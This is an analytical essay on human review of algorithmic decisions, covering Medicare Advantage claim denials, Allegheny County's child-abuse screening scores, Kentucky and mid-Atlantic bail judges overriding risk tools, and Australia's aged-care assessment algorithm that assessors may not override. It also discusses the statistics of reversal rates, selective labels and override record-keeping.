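These failures can happen without automation bias, because a reviewer can know that the output is wrong for a patient and sign anyway. STAT reported that naviHealth's physician reviewers deferred to the algorithm even when employees argued that a patient needed more time. Those physicians already had the formal power to disagree, unlike the assessors in Australia's aged-care system, who cannot change an algorithm's result. Teaching them about the limits of AI would do little if their workload and targets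 stayed the same.

### Why the reversal rate is not the error rate

Families of UnitedHealthcare patients sued the company in 2023. According to Medscape's *UHC Accused of Using AI to Skirt Doctor Orders, Deny Claims*, the families allege that the nH Predict algorithm has a 90% error rate, based on the share of denials that reviewers reverse on appeal, and that only 0.2% of policyholders appeal. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and nobody would re-examine the other 9,980. The error rate across all 10,000 could be anywhere from 0.18%, if all the unexamined denials were right, to 99.98%, if they were all wrong.

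In general, if *a* is the share of denials that patients appeal, *r* the share of appealed denials that were wrong, and *u* the share of unappealed denials that were wrong, then:

error rate = a × r + (1 − a) × u

The appeals data don't directly measure *u*. The complaint's 90% would be right only if unappealed denials were wrong about as often as appealed ones. Unappealed denials may be wrong less often, because patients with strong cases have more reason to appeal. But some patients with strong cases are too ill to appeal, or don't know that they can.

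Two other sets of figures leave almost as much uncertainty. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, from the advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, gives appeal figures for all Medicare Advantage plans in 2023. In *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) examined requests for *prior authorization* (the insurer's approval before care begins) for admission to skilled nursing facilities at 19 insurers in June 2024.

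| Denials | Appealed | Reversed on appeal | Lowest possible error rate | Highest possible error rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealthcare, as alleged | 0.2% | 90% | 0.18% | 99.98% | Medscape |
| All prior authorization, 2023 | 12% | 80% | 9.6% | 97.6% | HEALTH CARE un-covered |
| Nursing-facility admissions, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17.1% | 99.1% | HHS OIG |

If every reversal corrected an error, the 17.1% means that at least one denial in six was wrong. But some reversals may have other causes. A doctor may send new documents with an appeal. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care* suggests that insurers may also give in to avoid an independent review that could lower their quality ratings. The plaintiffs accuse UnitedHealth of approving appeals that reach the late stages so that nobody exhausts the process, according to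 Skilled Nursing News' *Lawsuit Against UnitedHealth Over AI-Based Denials of Post-Acute Care Moves Ahead* (2025). If that is true, the reversal rate is weaker evidence for their claim about errors. The American Hospital Association (AHA) reports that reversal rates for rehabilitation hospitals ranged from 14% to 86%. Differences that large may reflect how insurers handle appeals as well as how often they make mistakes.

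A wrong denial also differs from a wrong prediction. Insurers reversed 97% of the appealed denials naviHealth had issued, and UnitedHealthcare reversed 99.7%, according to a letter to the company from two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026). Both figures concern admissions in June 2024, a year after naviHealth says it stopped running nH Predict for them. They are good reason to worry about the first reviews, but they do not measure the model's accuracy. To learn the true error rate, an insurer could ask independent doctors to review a random sample of denials, including those nobody appealed.

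### The Senate investigation and the lawsuits

The majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations examined more than 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS. Their report, *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while the company was automating parts of its reviews. In 2021 the company tested a model other than nH Predict, and reviews became faster and denials more frequent. The minutes of an internal meeting attributed the extra denials to evidence the original reviewers had missed. A spokesperson, quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *UnitedHealth, CVS and Humana increasingly deploy AI and deny post-acute care claims*, said the report mischaracterized the company's practices and ignored Medicare criteria that demand closer scrutiny of such care.

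The investigation did not show that nH Predict caused the rise, and some later figures suggest other causes. UnitedHealthcare denied 12.6% of requests for skilled nursing facilities in 2022 and 12.9% in June 2024, although naviHealth had stopped running nH Predict reports for these requests between those dates. In June 2024, UnitedHealthcare also denied 66% of requests for rehabilitation hospitals, compared with an average of 41% at 16 smaller insurers, and naviHealth does not use nH Predict for those hospitals. The insurer's policies and incentives may therefore matter more than this model. But staff may have kept habits they learned while using the reports, so the before-and-after comparison is not conclusive.

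The lawsuit is still at an early stage. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who had fractured his leg and ankle. The complaint alleges that the insurer stopped paying for his rehabilitation after two and a half weeks of therapy, while his muscles were still weak, and rejected his appeal. He paid about $150,000 to stay in the facility until he died a year later.

In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The two contract claims that survived concern whether UnitedHealthcare kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025). In March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) required the company to hand over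 documents on nH Predict's design goals and on how it evaluates care coordinators, but not the source code. The court left the central dispute, whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions, for later. In August the parties were still arguing over a late defence, and the motions to certify a class were yet to come, according to *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026).

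Cigna faces a similar suit in California over PxDx. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs asked the court on October 30 to approve a class of 3 million people.

### US rules on AI in coverage decisions

A federal rule that took effect for 2024 prohibits Medicare Advantage plans from relying on an algorithm instead of the patient's individual circumstances, and requires a physician or other suitable professional to review any denial based on medical necessity. In February 2024, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, added in guidance that a predicted length of stay cannot by itself justify ending care. The guidance seems to cover the alleged use of nH Predict exactly, but it is hard to enforce because a reviewer influenced by the prediction can still cite Medicare's criteria in the denial.

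States have passed their own laws:

- California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, requires AI tools to take account of the patient's medical history and circumstances. Only a licensed professional competent in the clinical issues can deny care as medically unnecessary.
- Texas passed a law in 2025 that bars the use of automated systems to make such denials, wholly or partly.
- Nebraska's law, in force since January 2026, bars insurers from using AI as the sole basis for a denial.
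- Arizona's law, in force since July 2026, requires a medical director to review each denial individually, exercise independent judgment and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.

None of these provisions sets a minimum time for a review. Arizona's would probably prohibit signing denials in batches but allow a thirty-second review. California's comes closest to requiring a minimum of information, whereas PxDx, as ProPublica describes it, compares only codes. All of them leave the reviewer with formal authority to disagree, but none limits targets that discourage reviewers from using it. The EU's AI Act, by comparison, requires certain organisations to give human overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support. State laws generally don't apply to Medicare Advantage, so they would not have protected Lokken.

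A minimum review time would be a crude rule because some coding errors take only seconds to check. Regulators could instead require insurers to report how long reviews take and how often reviewers disagree with the software. The inspector general has recommended a more basic step, which is for CMS to regularly collect data on individual requests, including the type of care and the contractor involved. CMS neither accepted nor rejected the other recommendations, which included finding out why insurers reverse so many denials.

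### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, rarely required prior authorization before January 2026, when CMS began the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model, a six-year pilot in six states. Private companies use AI to help review requests for services such as spinal injections and skin substitutes, and a licensed clinician must make the final decision on any denial.

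CMS pays the companies a share of the savings from requests they deny. Mondaq's *New WISeR Model Aims To Leverage AI Technology To Reduce Costs* explains that a company earns nothing for a denial if the provider resubmits the request and wins approval within 120 days, and that CMS takes back the payment after a successful appeal. CMS also says it will penalize inappropriate decisions and high appeal rates, according to HPPR's *As AI becomes part of traditional Medicare reviews, Oklahomans worry they’ll lose* (2026). These safeguards are better than none, but most depend on someone challenging the denial, so the company keeps its share if doctors and patients give up.

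Cohere Health, which handles requests in Texas, says its technology only automates approvals and never denies care. Officials estimated that 62% of requests there were approved on the first attempt, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*. Even if humans made every other decision, they may have known that the software had not approved those requests, which could have influenced their decisions.

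The first results came out in October. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) describes a study by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett that compared the six pilot states with the rest of the country, before the pilot and during its first six months. Relative to the other states, use of epidural steroid injections fell by 15.0% and use of the other targeted services by 19.5%. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* adds that use of services not yet subject to prior authorization did not change significantly, which makes it more likely that the pilot caused the declines.

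Neprash said that the study cannot yet show whether the missing care was "wasteful or necessary". It also cannot isolate the effect of AI, because the other states had no comparable prior authorization programme without AI. Some of the missing care may only have been delayed. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* (2026) describes an Oklahoma rancher who spent ten hours on the road for one injection because he learned that he needed approval only when he arrived for his first appointment.

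CMS has ordered Virtix Health, which reviews requests in Washington State, to submit a plan for correcting its delays in completing reviews, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program*. Patients in pain need quick answers, but the company could satisfy the order by giving its clinicians less time for each case.

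## Child-protection screeners and judges who overrule risk scores

Giving insurance reviewers more freedom to disagree with their software would help patients only if the reviewers disagreed in the right cases. Hotline screeners in Pennsylvania and bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city both overrule risk scores regularly. The screeners often departed from scores that a software fault had made wrong, but most of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done alone.

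### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, runs a hotline for reports of suspected child abuse and neglect. The screener who takes a call decides whether to *screen in* the report, so that a caseworker investigates the family, or to screen it out. State law requires the county to investigate some reports, such as those of physical or sexual abuse. The county may dismiss other reports at its discretion, and the Allegheny Family Screening Tool helps screeners with these (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024).

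The county began using the tool in August 2016. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, describe how the first version worked:

1. The software gathered county records on every child and adult in the report, including earlier welfare contacts, criminal justice involvement and behavioural health.
2. For each child, one model estimated the probability of a placement outside the home, and another the probability of a further call to the hotline.
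3. The software converted each probability to a score from 1 to 20, with each number covering a twentieth of the range of cases.
4. The screener saw one number, which was the highest score that any child in the report had on either model.
5. If any child scored 18 or more for placement, the screen labelled the report a "mandatory screen-in", and the screener needed a supervisor's approval to screen it out.

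The label is misleading because a supervisor can approve exceptions. The tool showed no reasons for its score, but screeners had the information from the call and could search the county's records.

A second version of the tool replaced the first in December 2018, with changes to the predicted outcomes, the data and the screening policy. According to the department, the tool estimates the probability that a judge will order a child's removal from home within two years. Allegheny County's public web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes this as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm". Removal and harm are different, since a child can suffer harm that never reaches a court. A model that predicts removals perfectly would also predict any mistakes the courts make.

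### A fault that tested the screeners

After the launch, the county discovered that the software had been using some incorrect inputs, partly because database queries wrongly returned zeros. Most of the displayed scores were still right or nearly right. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores, which gave them both the score the screener saw and the score the screener should have seen for each report. Their data cover 11,802 reports from 2015 to 2017. If screeners had followed the displayed score, they would have screened in reports with the same displayed score equally often, whether or not it was correct.

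Screeners partly compensated for errors in the risk scores. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and around 30% of the rest. Caseworkers then opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others. Screeners were also less likely to follow a mistaken mandatory label. They screened in 66% of all reports with the label but 57% of those that should not have had it. They were worse at detecting scores that were too high, and outside the top range these overestimates made little difference to their decisions.

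The study is good evidence that people can limit the damage from a broken tool. It doesn't show that they can outperform a working one, because the "correct" score in the study is the same model's output with the right inputs.

The screeners may not have noticed any errors, either. A screener who ignored the score and decided from the call and the records would produce much the same pattern, because the correct score comes from those records. The data give this explanation some support, since reports that deserved the mandatory label were about as likely to be investigated whatever score the screen showed, even when it was more than 12 points too low. But screeners investigated 71% of such reports after the tool's launch, up from 58% before it, while the overall share of reports they screened in stayed near 45%. If the score caused that increase, it is unclear why it would influence screeners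 when it was right and not when it was badly wrong. Large errors may have been too rare to measure their effect well, or the tool may have led staff to search the records more carefully.

Some differences between the two scores had nothing to do with the fault. Records change as a case develops, for instance when a different adult becomes the suspected perpetrator. If investigations led to updates that raised the recalculated score, the families that screeners chose to investigate would appear to have been scored too low originally. The researchers expected such changes to matter less than the fault.

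In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Wildeman (2026) analyzed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said that the algorithm put too much weight on a family's history and had too little information about its circumstances, and they were unlikely to change their decision to match the score. This approach protects them well against faulty scores, but it also means they gain little from accurate ones.

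De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that the screeners had learned the job before the tool existed. They leave open whether staff hired later would do as well.

### Race and the screening decision

Screeners' overrides also seem to have reduced a racial gap. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues analysed four years of the county's decisions and interviewed screeners. If decisions had been based only on the score, the screen-in rate for Black children would have been 20 percentage points higher than for white children, compared with 9 points in the screeners' actual decisions. Screeners said they considered the family's whole situation and adjusted for what the algorithm could not take into account.

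County officials called the research hypothetical, because screeners can always override the tool. That description is fair, but the comparison is still useful for finding out what the screeners contribute. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (2022) repeated the work with updated data from the county and reached the same main conclusion.

*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) summarises the result as workers reducing bias by overriding "erroneous decisions". This goes further than the evidence, because a smaller gap could mean that screeners spared Black families needless investigations, or that they missed some Black children who needed help. To tell which, researchers would have to know what happened to the children whose scores the screeners overrode.

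De-Arteaga and colleagues found that screen-in rates fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children after the launch, so the tool and the screeners together did not widen the racial gap that existed without the tool. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, found that giving workers a risk score reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children. These workers improved by using the score, whereas Cheng's screeners improved on the score by disagreeing with it. The researchers who ran the experiment suggest that a low score led workers to compare a Black child with other low-risk children instead of relying on a stereotype. Both effects can occur in the same office if the score helps at the low end of its range and overstates the racial gap at the high end.

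The county still uses the tool, which remains disputed. *Incident 502*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes an American Civil Liberties Union analysis that found the tool led to higher screen-in rates for Black families and gave higher scores to households with disabled residents. *The Number That Knocks* (PMC Intelligence Desk, 2026), a campaigning newsletter, reports that a federal inquiry into disability discrimination has been open since 2022 without public findings. It also reports that the federal government this year offered up to ten grants of $400,000 to $600,000 each for child-welfare agencies to try predictive tools.

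### Kentucky's bail reform

In Kentucky, overrides had the opposite effect on a racial gap. Judges there set *bail*, the conditions, often including a payment, on which an arrested person can leave jail before trial. A court officer describes the case to the judge by phone, and the judge decides in a few minutes. The officer also uses a checklist to work out the person's risk level for *pretrial misconduct*, meaning missing a court date or getting arrested again.

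In June 2011 a state law began recommending release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. A judge who disagreed had to give a reason, but saying "flight risk" to the officer was enough.

Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, compared more than a million Kentucky criminal cases from before and after the law. Judges changed how they set bail, but only slightly more people got out of jail, and the change faded as judges returned to their old habits. The comparison also includes the effects of anything else that changed over the period, and the same law told police to make fewer arrests for minor offences.

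Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, tried to isolate the effect of the recommendation. She left out offences affected by the policing change and compared low- and moderate-risk cases with high-risk cases, which got no recommendation. Release without money bail rose by about 50% in the low- and moderate-risk cases relative to the high-risk ones. The law also made officers report the risk level, so some of the rise could have come from judges hearing it for the first time. Albright estimates that judges had already been using the risk level in about 80% of cases, and attributes a rise of 30% to 40% in borderline cases to the recommendation itself.

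Judges still often overrode the recommendation, which covered 90% of cases. Before the law, they had released only 32% of defendants without money bail, and a 50% increase would bring that to 48%. In an earlier version of the paper, Albright found that the recommendations widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite two causes from that work. Judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often, and judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

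Differences between counties can produce a racial gap in bail decisions even if no judge treats Black and white defendants differently. Suppose a risk tool recommends lenient bail for 900 white and 100 Black defendants in one county, where judges follow 60% of the recommendations, and for 500 of each in another, where judges follow 30%. Across both counties, 49% of these white defendants get lenient bail, compared with 35% of the Black defendants.

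This may help explain why Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities in detention after allowing for regional trends. The two researchers also measured different outcomes, and a bail requirement doesn't always lead to detention because some people can afford to pay. Neither result shows whether a particular override was wrong. A judge may have known something about a defendant that the checklist left out, and two people with the same score can face quite different charges.

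### Selective labels

You can't check overrides by counting how many turned out well. Suppose a judge sees 100 defendants and releases 80. An algorithm would also release 80, but not quite the same ones.

| Defendants | Number | Judge's decision | Algorithm's choice | Later misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose release | 70 | release | release | 10 |
| Judge overrides to release | 10 | release | detain | 3 |
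| Judge overrides to detain | 10 | detain | release | unknown |
| Both choose detention | 10 | detain | detain | unknown |

Seven of the ten people the judge released against the algorithm's advice committed no misconduct, but the algorithm would have released ten other people in their place. Of the 80 people the judge released, 13 committed misconduct, a rate of 16.25%. The algorithm's rate would have been (10 + *x*) out of 80, where *x* is the number of people in the third row who would have committed misconduct if released. Since *x* could be anything from 0 to 10, that rate could be anywhere from 12.5% to 25%. The judge did better if *x* is more than 3 and worse if it is less. The court has no data on *x* because those ten people were in jail.

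This is the *selective labels* problem. The decision determines which outcomes anyone can see, and the missing ones are not a random sample. Insurers' appeal figures have a similar gap, because nobody re-examines the denials that patients accept.

In child protection, the unseen cases are mostly the families that screeners turn away. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, a study for Allegheny County, counted a decision to screen out a child as accurate if nobody reported the child again within two months, so screening out a child whose abuse went unreported would count as accurate. Outcomes are also hard to interpret for families that are investigated, because help from the county might prevent the removal that the model predicted.

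### Bail judges against the algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found a way to estimate the missing number. They studied 37,855 cases before 62 bail judges in a mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges received a report with a recommendation to release or detain and two risk scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest. They overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain.

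Without further assumptions, these data provide almost no information about the judges' skill. The misconduct rates under the judges' decisions are known, but the rate under the algorithm depends on how the detained defendants would have behaved if released. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm is 98% if all of those defendants would have behaved well, and zero if all of them would have committed misconduct.

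The researchers could learn more because of how the court assigns cases. Judges work rotating shifts around the clock, and a defendant gets whichever judge is on duty, so over many cases the judges see similar groups of people. Some judges release nearly everyone below a given risk score, so the misconduct rate among the people they release is close to the rate for everyone below that score, including the defendants whom stricter judges would have detained. Where no judge released everyone, the researchers plotted the misconduct rate among the defendants each judge released against the share that judge released, and extended the line to 100%. They repeated this at different score cutoffs to see how the algorithm would have done at each judge's own release rate. Comparing at the same rate means a judge doesn't look unskilled merely for being more lenient than the algorithm.

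On this estimate, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. Misconduct among the people they released was on average 2.4 percentage points higher than if the algorithm had released the same number of people. The other 10% of judges did better.

The paper also reports that 69% of the judges did worse than random selection would have. This figure is much less certain, with a standard error of 14.1 points and a 95% confidence interval of about 41% to 97%. A related finding is that releasing all 37,855 defendants in the sample would have lowered the misconduct rate among those released from 15.9% to 14.7%. The number who committed misconduct would still have risen, from roughly 5,000 to about 5,600, because more defendants would have been released.

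One objection is that the judges may have had aims other than preventing misconduct, even though the law in this city doesn't allow them to consider any. The researchers repeated the analysis for different kinds of misconduct and different groups of defendants, and at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm in every group. The method also depends on extending the line correctly. When the researchers extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best case for the judges beyond that point, 87% still did worse.

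The algorithm was a simple points system, so its advantage did not come from sophisticated machine learning. A more complex model lowered misconduct by only another 0.4 percentage points.

### When overriding helps

The better judges overrode about as often as the rest and used the information in the algorithm in much the same way, but they used other information differently. The weaker judges were harder on defendants who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicted misconduct very well. In a survey, the weaker judges also gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges gave more to mental health, substance abuse and money.

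Weaker judges also reacted to irrelevant events. After a case in which a defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate for other defendants was 5.6 percentage points lower over the next four shifts. The better judges showed no clear change. Angelova and colleagues interpret this as a failure to ignore noise, but Albright points out that the judges may instead have feared public criticism.

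These results don't contradict the Allegheny study. The screeners were dealing with a score that had faulty inputs, while the judges were dealing with a working algorithm. Screeners also heard the call and could look up the records behind the score. The judges usually decided from a written report before speaking to the defendant, and the hearing that followed typically lasted under five minutes. An override is more likely to help when the person has relevant information that the model lacks, and these judges had little chance to get any.

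Other studies that Angelova and colleagues cite also found mixed results. Managers who often overruled a hiring test made worse hires, and most departures from guidelines for treating an irregular heartbeat had no measurable justification. But doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients, perhaps because they know when the guidelines don't apply.

Letting only the good judges override would be difficult because the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify them reliably, even with hundreds of cases each. Performance was fairly stable, though, with a correlation of 0.64 between a judge's earlier and later results after allowing for noise. Judges' backgrounds did little to help identify the good ones. Former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges, but this was the only significant result among several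 traits tested, so it could be chance.

### What an override record has to contain

To test whether overrides help, an agency needs at least five things in its records:

- The output that the person saw, including any recommendation, with the time and the model version. Recalculating it later is not enough. De-Arteaga and colleagues could not reproduce the Allegheny fault, so they could study it only because the county had kept the displayed scores.
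- The action, and who took it. Without names or codes for the judges, Angelova and colleagues would have found the average loss but not the minority who did better. The agency also has to record agreements, since overrides mean little without something to compare them with.
- The reason. A screener may think that the score is wrong, or may accept it and screen out the report because a caseworker visited last week. Only the first is evidence about the model.
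- Any information that the model lacked, such as a caller's statement that a violent partner has moved out. If entries like this turn out to predict outcomes, the developers can add them to the model, and if they don't, supervisors can tell staff to stop relying on them.
- The outcome, with a note of whether the decision made it impossible to observe. A detained defendant's clean record should not count as good behaviour.

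Even a complete record cannot supply the missing outcomes. To estimate them, an agency needs a comparison like the one the rotating shifts provided. Assigning reports to screeners at random, where workload allows, would be an inexpensive way to get one and wouldn't require anyone to make a decision they thought was wrong.

There is no good count of how many agencies keep such records, but the studies suggest that the reason for an override is often missing. Kentucky's data do not show what the judge and the officer discussed. In the mid-Atlantic city, officers noted aggravating factors in about 10% of cases, but the researchers had to extract them from copies of the reports and survey the judges about their thinking. Wildeman needed verbatim transcripts to learn how caseworkers talk about scores. Hospital prescribing software has fields for the reason, but prescribers often enter whatever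 closes the alert.

### The case against keeping records

The most practical objection is time, since a Kentucky judge who decides in a few minutes by phone cannot write a paragraph about each case. Asking for a short entry of the same length whether the person agrees or disagrees with the score would at least avoid making agreement the quicker choice, though it would mean more entries.

People may also give the safest reason, such as "flight risk", which is hard to dispute but gives a researcher almost no information. Even a sincere reason may be one they thought of afterwards, since Wildeman's caseworkers explained their disagreements by criticising the algorithm in general terms. It would be better to ask for a specific fact that someone can check, such as the date a partner moved out.

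The most serious objection to recording overrides is that it puts officials who disagree with a score at risk. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* models a recommendation as a default that decision-makers are reluctant to depart from, such as a high-risk score that a judge hesitates to overrule. Albright gives the example of a Milwaukee prosecutor who faced calls for removal after a defendant released on low bail killed someone. Those calls were partly based on the mismatch between the bail and the risk assessment. A written override would make it easier to bring such a case against an official, while an official who followed a bad score could blame the score.

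The strength of this pressure will vary. Allegheny's screeners needed a supervisor's approval to depart from a mandatory label, and they still screened out 34% of the reports with that label. The approval may even have protected them, because somebody else then shared the responsibility. An agency could reduce the pressure further by using the records only to study groups of decisions and not to discipline individuals. But a parent who wants to challenge an investigation has a legitimate interest in seeing why the screener disagreed with the score in that case, and promising the screener confidentiality would obstruct this.

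## Australia's aged-care algorithm and the assessors who cannot overrule it

To assess older Australians for home care, assessors interview them and enter the answers into software, which assigns a funding level and a priority in the queue. Since November 2025, assessors have been unable to replace a result they think is wrong. Allegheny County's screeners, by contrast, could depart from a mandatory label if a supervisor agreed.

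The software is called the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT). Its results determine what people get from Support at Home, a national programme that pays for services such as nursing and cleaning so that older people can stay in their homes. At the end of June 2026, more than 390,000 people had ongoing packages and over 106,000 were waiting for their approved level of help, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*.

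### From interview to funding level

An assessment has five steps:

1. An assessor interviews the person, by phone in about 24% of cases. A complex case can take three hours.
2. The assessor records answers about mobility, memory, daily tasks and the person's circumstances, using up to 11 clinically validated tests where they apply.
3. One algorithm turns the answers into a level from 1 to 8, worth between A$10,731 and A$78,106 a year. A separate algorithm sets the priority, which affects how long the person waits.
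4. The assessor writes a support plan to fit the funding.
5. A second person, the assessment delegate, checks that the assessor has filled in the tool properly and formally approves the result.

Delegates can check only the answers, so their oversight is limited. They may have the time and skill to spot a bad result, but they lack the authority to change it. Officials nonetheless told a Senate inquiry that the delegate was "a point of check and balance", according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*.

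Assessors can also type notes, which feed into the support plan but not the algorithm. If an assessor writes that a man's wife does all the lifting and is about to have surgery, those facts affect his funding only if one of the structured questions captures them.

The department that runs the system says the funding algorithm considers what a person can do, how well their needs are already met, and "compounding factors" that complicate their care. The rules made under the Aged Care Act set out the first two but omit the regression equations for the third, which combine several factors into one number. In an October 2025 email, an official pointed out this omission and wrote that the algorithm was "not a black box model". That is fair in the sense that experts with all the formulas could check them, but a family with only the published rules could not recalculate its own result.

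### No published measure of accuracy

A proper test of such a tool would assess many people, record the services they then received and check whether these met their needs. There is no public evidence that anyone has done this, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*. Instead, experts used the answers to estimate how much support people would need. The tool also combines 11 tests, each with its own errors, which can add up.

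The department defends the algorithm mainly by citing the amount of data behind it. It collected 22,002 assessments in a three-month trial that began in April 2023, and later used more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 to adjust the algorithm. The department can use these assessments to work out how many people would fall into each level, but it needs an independent measure of people's needs to check whether the levels are right.

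Some of the trial data were also sparse. In a review that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom-of-information law, the consultancy Taylor Fry reported that fewer than 3% of participants had taken the tests for incontinence or depression, probably because few met the criteria for them. Assessors rarely used the cognition tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them.

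In an April 2026 letter to ministers, the Australian and New Zealand Society for Geriatric Medicine warned that the IAT doesn't adequately capture frailty, which the society called the leading predictor of hospitalisation and death in older Australians. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA to spend $18m on review of controversial assessment algorithm* reports that the letter also criticised how the tool handles poor sight and hearing, early nutritional risks and elder abuse. The letter is expert opinion and doesn't measure how often the tool is wrong. But nobody has published a performance standard that the IAT meets, so there is no basis for assuming that the tool is technically adequate and that the ban on overrides is the only problem.

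### How assessors lost the override

The tool originally had an override. According to HelloCare (2025), a small 2022 trial with actors playing older people included it, and a May 2025 workforce guide allowed assessors to accept or adjust the result. But officials told the Senate inquiry that the government had decided to remove the override in the run-up to the 2024–25 budget, about a year before the guide came out.

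Taylor Fry's review gave no support for this decision. The consultants considered whether the trial data were good enough to build a classification system that would run alongside funding decisions in 2024–25. They thought it prudent to run such a system for a while before it affected anyone's funding. They said their scope did not include whether the system would perform well enough to remove the human decision-maker, and they urged the department not to rely solely on their opinions.

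The department prepared a notice to go out on 31 October 2025, the day before Support at Home began. In it, officials told assessors not to use the override function to change someone's ongoing home-support level, for example from 3 to 4. Assessors could still override the result to recommend residential care or certain short-term services, such as end-of-life care. In talking points for calls to the assessment organisations, officials wrote that assessors "must" accept the result for ongoing home support.

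The talking points also suggested answers to likely questions, including how anyone would know that the algorithm was right once assessors could no longer exercise clinical judgement. The answer to that one cited the data from over 22,000 assessments. Taylor Fry had reviewed those data but had not examined that question.

The override button stayed in the software, but an assessor who used it would have to enter a reason. The department planned to monitor overrides and raise improper ones with the assessment organisations, gently at first. It could have used the same records to find out where assessors thought the algorithm was failing. Officials later could not tell the Senate inquiry how often delegates had challenged a result.

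The department cited rule 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules as the legal basis for the ban. Scarr (2026), in *Senate Speech*, objected that the rule doesn't mention overrides and that he had found the ban in a user guide. But a rule that fixes the criteria for each level can exclude other choices without mentioning overrides. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, later agreed that the law gives assessors no power to replace the result.

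### A discretion that never reached the software

In August 2025, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* described the opposite problem in a welfare system. The framework monitors whether unemployed people attend appointments and look for work, and can stop their payments if they don't. Parliament had changed the law to let officials decide whether to cancel a payment, but the agencies never built that discretion into the software, which kept cancelling payments automatically.

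The Ombudsman found the cancellations unlawful. There were 964 between April 2022 and July 2024, according to Green Left's *Ombudsman releases scathing report on ‘Robodebt 2.0’* (2025). The software may have followed its specification in every case, so testing it against that specification might not have revealed a problem.

In the unemployment system, the law allowed judgement but the software did not allow for it, so the welfare agencies needed to change their software and procedures to match the law. In aged care, the software had a button for exercising judgement but assessors had no legal authority to use it, so reprogramming the IAT's buttons would not give them any new power. An older person whose level is too low also has a weaker legal complaint than a jobseeker whose payment the agency cancelled unlawfully, because the delegate may have followed the rules exactly.

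### What the review requests show

People who disagree with their level can ask the department for a review within 28 days. By early June 2026, 989 had done so, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25, according to Liao, in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*. (SBS News' *Never seen anything so complicated* gives 178 for the earlier year and dates the 989 to March.)

Requests for review rose faster than assessments did. The department completed 212,549 assessments between November and early June, so the 989 requests equal 0.47% of assessments. If it completed at least 200,000 in 2024–25, the earlier rate was no more than 0.09%. Publicity may have encouraged more people to complain. Until November, assessors could also settle some disagreements themselves before they became requests for review.

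The department had finalised 606 of the requests:

| Outcome | Requests | Share of 606 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision affirmed | 92 | 15% |
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 | 22% |
| Request withdrawn | 215 | 35% |
| No legal standing | 102 | 17% |
| Not accounted for in the published figures | 65 | 11% |

Reviewers decided 224 cases on their merits and changed 132 of them (59%). The health minister, Mark Butler, called the number of changed decisions "vanishingly small", which is true as a share of all assessments (132 of 212,549, or 0.06%).

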